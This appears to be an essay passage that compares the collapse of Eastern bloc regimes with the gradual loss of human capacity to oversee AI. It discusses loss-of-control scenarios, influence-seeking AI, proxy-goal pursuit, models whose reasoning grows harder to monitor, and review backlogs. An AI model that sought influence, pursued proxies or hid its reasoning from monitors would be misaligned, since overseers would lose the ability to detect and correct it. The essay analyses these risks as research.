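If Western creditors had forgiven much of the debt in the early 1980s, governments could have imported more food and machinery. If this had added 1 to E from year 3 of the model onwards, the ten-year risk with both changes would have fallen from 55 to 23 per cent. But E falls by a third of a point each year, so relief of this size would offset only three years of decline.

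The way governments acted when the pressure eased suggests that erosion would have continued. After the IMF rescue of 1982, Kádár blocked further reform, and Hungary was soon borrowing heavily again. The West German loans of 1983 and 1984 restored East Germany's credit, but Hertle judges that they could not help it overcome the crises that grew from the middle of the decade. Poland gained temporary relief of a kind by not paying Western governments for several years, but it lost access to new credit as a result. Debt relief would probably have delayed collapse, perhaps past Gorbachev's time in office, but it is less likely to have prevented it unless creditors had also insisted on reforms that worked.

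Borrowing probably affected the order and manner of the collapse more than the eventual outcome. Without Western loans, Gierek could not have built so many factories in Poland or kept meat so cheap, and the conflict over food prices might have come to a head in the 1970s, when Soviet troops were still ready to intervene. By 1989 the Polish and Hungarian regimes would have had no Western creditors to satisfy, and so less reason to negotiate with their opponents. They might then have lasted longer and ended less peacefully. Czechoslovakia and Albania lost their communist governments without heavy debts, but revolutions in more indebted countries may have helped bring those governments down, so the two cases do not show what would have happened if no Soviet ally had borrowed.

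A Soviet leader willing to intervene in 1989 would probably have made the most difference. In the model, keeping G at 3 reduces the ten-year risk from 55 to 6 per cent. Force had preserved communist rule in Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1981, and in 1989 the leader might not have had to send troops. By Harrison's reasoning about reputation, if people had expected Soviet intervention, fewer would have challenged the regimes and fewer party reformers would have dared to share power.

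Gaidar gives the best reason for doubting that force could have worked for long. Writing about the hardliners' attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, he asks whether grain would have appeared even if they had found a division willing to crush the crowds. But the Soviet economy was much worse off in 1991 than in 1989. If Moscow had intervened in 1989, it would have lost its Western credit and had to make severe cuts at home, but it could still have kept the allied parties in power for some years.

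Such a leader would have had to be in power well before autumn 1989. By September, Poland had a non-communist prime minister and Hungary had opened its border. Restoring the guarantee by then would have meant invading countries whose governments had chosen reform, a much larger undertaking than keeping the threat in place.

### Did stagnation end the guarantee?

The Soviet Union, which provided the guarantee, was stagnating too, so falling reserves may have made it more likely to withdraw that guarantee. The model so far treats the withdrawal as a separate event. Whether the two were linked greatly affects how much of the collapse can be attributed to the economy.

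If there is a 10 per cent chance that the guarantee ends after year 8, whatever happens to the economy, eroding reserves raise the ten-year risk from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent. But stagnation weakens the patron as well as the allies. If it raises the chance of withdrawal from 10 to 80 per cent, the ten-year risk with stagnation becomes (0.8 × 55) + (0.2 × 6), or about 45 per cent. Under this assumption, stagnation accounts for most of the risk, although it would seldom have brought down an ally while the guarantee lasted.

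There is some direct evidence that the allies' debts made Moscow less willing to support them. Grieveson and colleagues report Zubok's finding that the Soviet elite increasingly saw the allies as a burden. In 1986 Jaruzelski told the Soviet prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, that debt had "handcuffed" the Polish economy and that Moscow could let Poland live or perish. Soviet leaders rejected proposals for closer economic ties with Hungary and East Germany. After a visit to Prague in 1987, Gorbachev said he had told the Czechoslovak leaders not to count on living at Soviet expense. However, this evidence is mostly about money, and a government that refuses to subsidise an ally may still be prepared to invade it.

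Soviet weakness also directly reduced the allied governments' means of staying in power. Hertle argues that economic crisis forced Moscow to accept Western demands on human rights at the East–West talks in Vienna. There, in January 1989, East Germany promised under steady Soviet pressure to guarantee by law its citizens' right to leave the country and return. The closed border had been one of the East German government's most important means of staying in power, because it kept dissatisfied people from leaving.

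Economic need better explains why Gorbachev did not restore the guarantee than why he gave it up. He had begun to withdraw it in 1986, when Western banks were still lending freely to the Soviet Union. By the autumn of 1989 the banks had turned Moscow down, and if it had sent in troops, it would have lost the only large loans it could still hope for. E and G were therefore partly dependent, and stagnation probably contributed more to the collapse than the 6 per cent risk from erosion alone suggests. But the dependence was weak, since earlier Soviet leaders had responded to the same economic weakness by demanding more from the allies, and a different general secretary could plausibly have kept the guarantee into the 1990s.

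## Slow loss of oversight capacity as a precondition of losing control of AI

Some AI researchers worry that people could lose control of AI gradually, as their ability to supervise it declines, and discover in a crisis that they cannot regain it. Similarly, the ruling parties of the Soviet Union's Eastern bloc allies fell within months after their reserves had shrunk for years. These researchers do not make this comparison themselves, and it fits some parts of the problem much better than others.

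### Gradual loss of control in AI research

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two slow routes to failure that he thought more likely than a sudden takeover by one powerful AI system. In one, AI becomes far better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals that are hard to measure, such as less crime. People correct the measures for a while, until the job becomes too complex for them. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because many people really are getting richer.

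In the other scenario, some AI systems have come to seek influence, and society depends on so much automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then makes a few systems fail, and their failure causes others to fail. Christiano wrote that none of these concerns was new, but the post set out clearly how a slow decline could end in a sudden breakdown.

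Kulveit and colleagues (2025) later developed the slow part of this account. They wrote about gradual disempowerment, in which the economy, culture and the state each stop serving human preferences as AI spreads through them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises this process, including a final stage in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

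*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) reviews two relevant distinctions. The first, which it traces to Atoosa Kasirzadeh and others, is between decisive loss of control, a quick and open takeover, and accumulative loss, in which vulnerabilities build up until a trigger sets off the failure. Accumulative loss has much the same structure as Stone's preconditions and triggers. The second, from the International AI Safety Report, is between active loss of control, in which an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The Eastern bloc is most useful as a comparison for loss that is both accumulative and passive.

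Chin and colleagues complain that writers on this subject seldom define control, and they propose defining it as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, with enough capacity to deal with obstacles. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance if they no longer notice mistakes. For the people who supervise AI, control is the ability to set goals, notice when something is undermining them and correct course, which might be called overseer capacity.

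### Skilled reviewers as reserves

For AI's overseers, the equivalent of the allied regimes' reserves is skilled reviewers, time to review, and the ability to do the work without AI if they have to switch it off. There are few good figures for these, but the repair of software flaws gives some idea of how far AI can outpace human checking.

In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, started Project Glasswing, which uses AI to search important software for security flaws. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months. Staff had reviewed about 6,000 of them, and the company named human capacity as the bottleneck. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two years even if the models found nothing more.

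VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, reported 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by early November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September.

These numbers make repair look slower than it was. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of the unfixed findings to the software's maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Most of the rest had apparently not reached anyone who could repair them. If only the fixed findings and those 4,866 are counted, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent of the whole ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and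 quietly repair in their own products.

The backlog is good evidence that AI can produce work much faster than people can check it, but only weak evidence that overseer capacity is falling, since the number of reviewers may not have dropped. The flaws also existed before anyone found them, so a longer list may eventually mean safer software. Checking software for flaws is also only a rough proxy for checking what AI systems themselves do.

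AI might clear the backlog it created. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet (2026), in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two models to repair six serious and complicated flaws under a range of conditions. The models seldom repaired a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers, who work for the security company 1Password, concluded that such repairs still needed skilled engineers who knew the software. Newer models have since replaced both models, so the success rate may already be higher.

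### Checking put off while reliance grows

Western loans let bloc governments avoid choosing between consumption and investment. An organisation that accepts AI work without checking it avoids a similar choice between moving fast and knowing what its systems are doing. Later work builds on the unchecked work, and staff get less practice doing the job themselves, so catching up on the checking becomes harder the longer the organisation waits.

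Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, report a similar pattern from 14 interviews with specialists in security, AI safety and related fields. As AI agents prove useful, the people using them review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to. This is expert judgement, and the study did not measure how much less carefully people were checking.

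Reliance on AI is easier to document. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. If so, Anthropic, one of the companies most responsible for supervising AI, now depends heavily on it, though the estimate does not show how much of the AI's work people check.

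Human attention is like hard currency here, because overseers can run short of it and cannot issue more. AI systems can review almost unlimited amounts of one another's work, but this helps only if the reviewing system catches what the other one missed. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai argue more generally that layered safety measures protect people only to the extent that the layers fail in different circumstances. If three checks each miss one error in ten, one error in a thousand gets past all three when their failures are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same errors. A company that uses closely related models to write, test and approve its code may have a rate closer to one in ten than it realizes.

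Foreign debt has creditors, who can make a borrower face its problem early. The credit squeeze of 1982 was painful, but it alerted bloc leaders while Soviet protection was still in place. An organisation with unchecked AI work has no equivalent of a creditor, so its first warning might be a serious failure.

### Dependence on the company under review

By 1989 East Germany was seeking money from a government that wanted the East German ruling party to give up its monopoly on power. Outside overseers of AI have a milder version of this problem, because they rely on AI companies for access and information.

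Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published text of METR's review of the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster.

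That reason is plausible, and the redactions are no sign that the company was hiding a danger. METR was also in a far better position than the IMF was in Hungary, where the central bank supplied false figures for years. METR saw the evidence and had the right to disclose that there were redactions. But readers outside the company have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and an evaluator that needs to be invited back has some reason to accept terms it dislikes.

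### Flattering figures and harder measurements

Bloc statistics were predictably too favorable because the people who compiled them gained from good news. Christiano describes the same fault when he contrasts reported crime with actual crime, and he lists appearing prosperous among the easily measured goals that AI might pursue at the expense of real ones.

Measurements of AI are also becoming less certain, though for a different reason. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. To test such models,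 evaluators need tasks that take a skilled person days, and people to attempt them for comparison.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR treated its human completion times as exact, although some came from only a few attempts, or from an estimate where no human had succeeded. Allowing for uncertainty in these times changed the doubling time of the horizons by less than 10 per cent in every version of the reanalysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

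The gap between tests and ordinary work may be larger still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's reports of their internal AI use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Overseers therefore have a fairly good estimate of how fast AI capabilities are growing but a poor one of their current level. This makes it harder for them to notice trouble, but the bloc's weakness was different. Naam's comparison suggests that the benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice, which would mean that overseers have more time than they fear. METR's time horizon also doesn't directly measure how well anyone is supervising these models.

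Research on what happens inside models bears more directly on supervision. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Supervisors have relied largely on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, and Lindsey expects this to catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

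As one means of noticing trouble gets weaker, another is improving. Anthropic already runs monitors that use a model's internal activity, although Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Nobody yet knows whether they will be ready in time.

### What serves as the backstop

The Soviet army was the Eastern bloc's last safeguard against collapse, and the threat of sabotage by rival states might be a similar safeguard against losing control of AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would provoke its rivals to disable the project, by cyberattack or even by striking data centres. They think a state about to lose control of its AI would provoke the same response, because the loss of control would endanger everyone.

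Such a threat might stop a single reckless project, but it would do little about a slow loss of oversight. That loss would spread through offices, hospitals and ministries in many countries at once, so rivals would have no obvious target, and they would probably be growing dependent on AI too.

The present limits of AI systems are a more convincing safeguard, because a lapse in supervision does little harm while the unsupervised system cannot achieve much on its own. But as with the Soviet guarantee, which Gorbachev ended by a political decision, the overseers did not create this protection and cannot count on keeping it. The limits are receding because companies are working hard to remove them.

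In the hazard model, a protected regime was almost as likely to survive its first eight years with shrinking reserves (97 per cent) as with full ones (99 per cent). Its leaders could therefore learn almost nothing from having survived about the danger they would face without protection. Similarly, a company that halves its checking of AI work and has no serious accident for several years has learned very little about whether the cut was safe. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never have a medium-sized one as a warning.

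Soviet stagnation was only loosely connected with Moscow's decision to stop protecting its Eastern bloc allies. The corresponding risks from AI could be more closely linked, because greater capability could increase both. More capable AI gives people more reason to rely on it, which could weaken their capacity to oversee it, and it can also do more damage when nobody is watching.

### Where the comparison breaks down

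Many Eastern Europeans hid their grievances while protest was dangerous, but AI systems may have no grievances to hide. If so, there is no hidden opposition waiting for the overseers to weaken, and poor supervision might lead to a long series of ordinary mistakes without a collapse. Christiano thinks training could produce systems that seek influence, but says he does not know how often it would. If training hardly ever produces such systems, the case for a sudden failure is considerably weaker.

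The events of 1989 also freed people. The overseers in this comparison are dictatorships that relied heavily on censorship, closed borders and the threat of force to stay in power. Their history may help explain how control fails, but it doesn't show who should have control or how they should keep it. The aftermath differs too. Poles could vote out the governments that followed communism, whereas the International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, defines a loss-of-control scenario as one with "no clear path to regaining control".

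Dependence on AI can also strengthen the overseers, whereas most bloc borrowers got little from their loans that helped to repay them. Anthropic aimed to match the combined ability of all the outside participants in its reward programme to find weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that an automated system met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The result shows that some checking can become faster as models improve, but not that AI can supervise AI, because these safeguards stop people from misusing AI. Overseers whose tools improve as quickly as their reliance grows could resemble South Korea, whose growing exports probably saved it from a debt crisis.

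The historical evidence is also thin, since the six regimes were not independent cases and the figures in the hazard model are invented. The model can show that a quiet record is compatible with serious erosion, but it can't be used to estimate how likely we are to lose control of AI. The pace also differs, since the allied economies weakened over some fifteen years, while the time horizon METR measures for AI models doubles in under four months.

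Institutions may adapt before any of this becomes critical. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If the paper's view is right, organisations will hand over their harder decisions slowly, and overseers will have time to learn.

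Kapoor and colleagues call existing institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reform, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. The Eastern bloc's record gives some reason to worry that such reform will be delayed, because leaders such as Kádár postponed reforms once the immediate danger had passed. Democracies have an advantage because voters, courts and journalists can force corrections that those in charge would rather put off, but only if they know something is wrong. A backstop that hides the effects of weak oversight would keep them from finding out.
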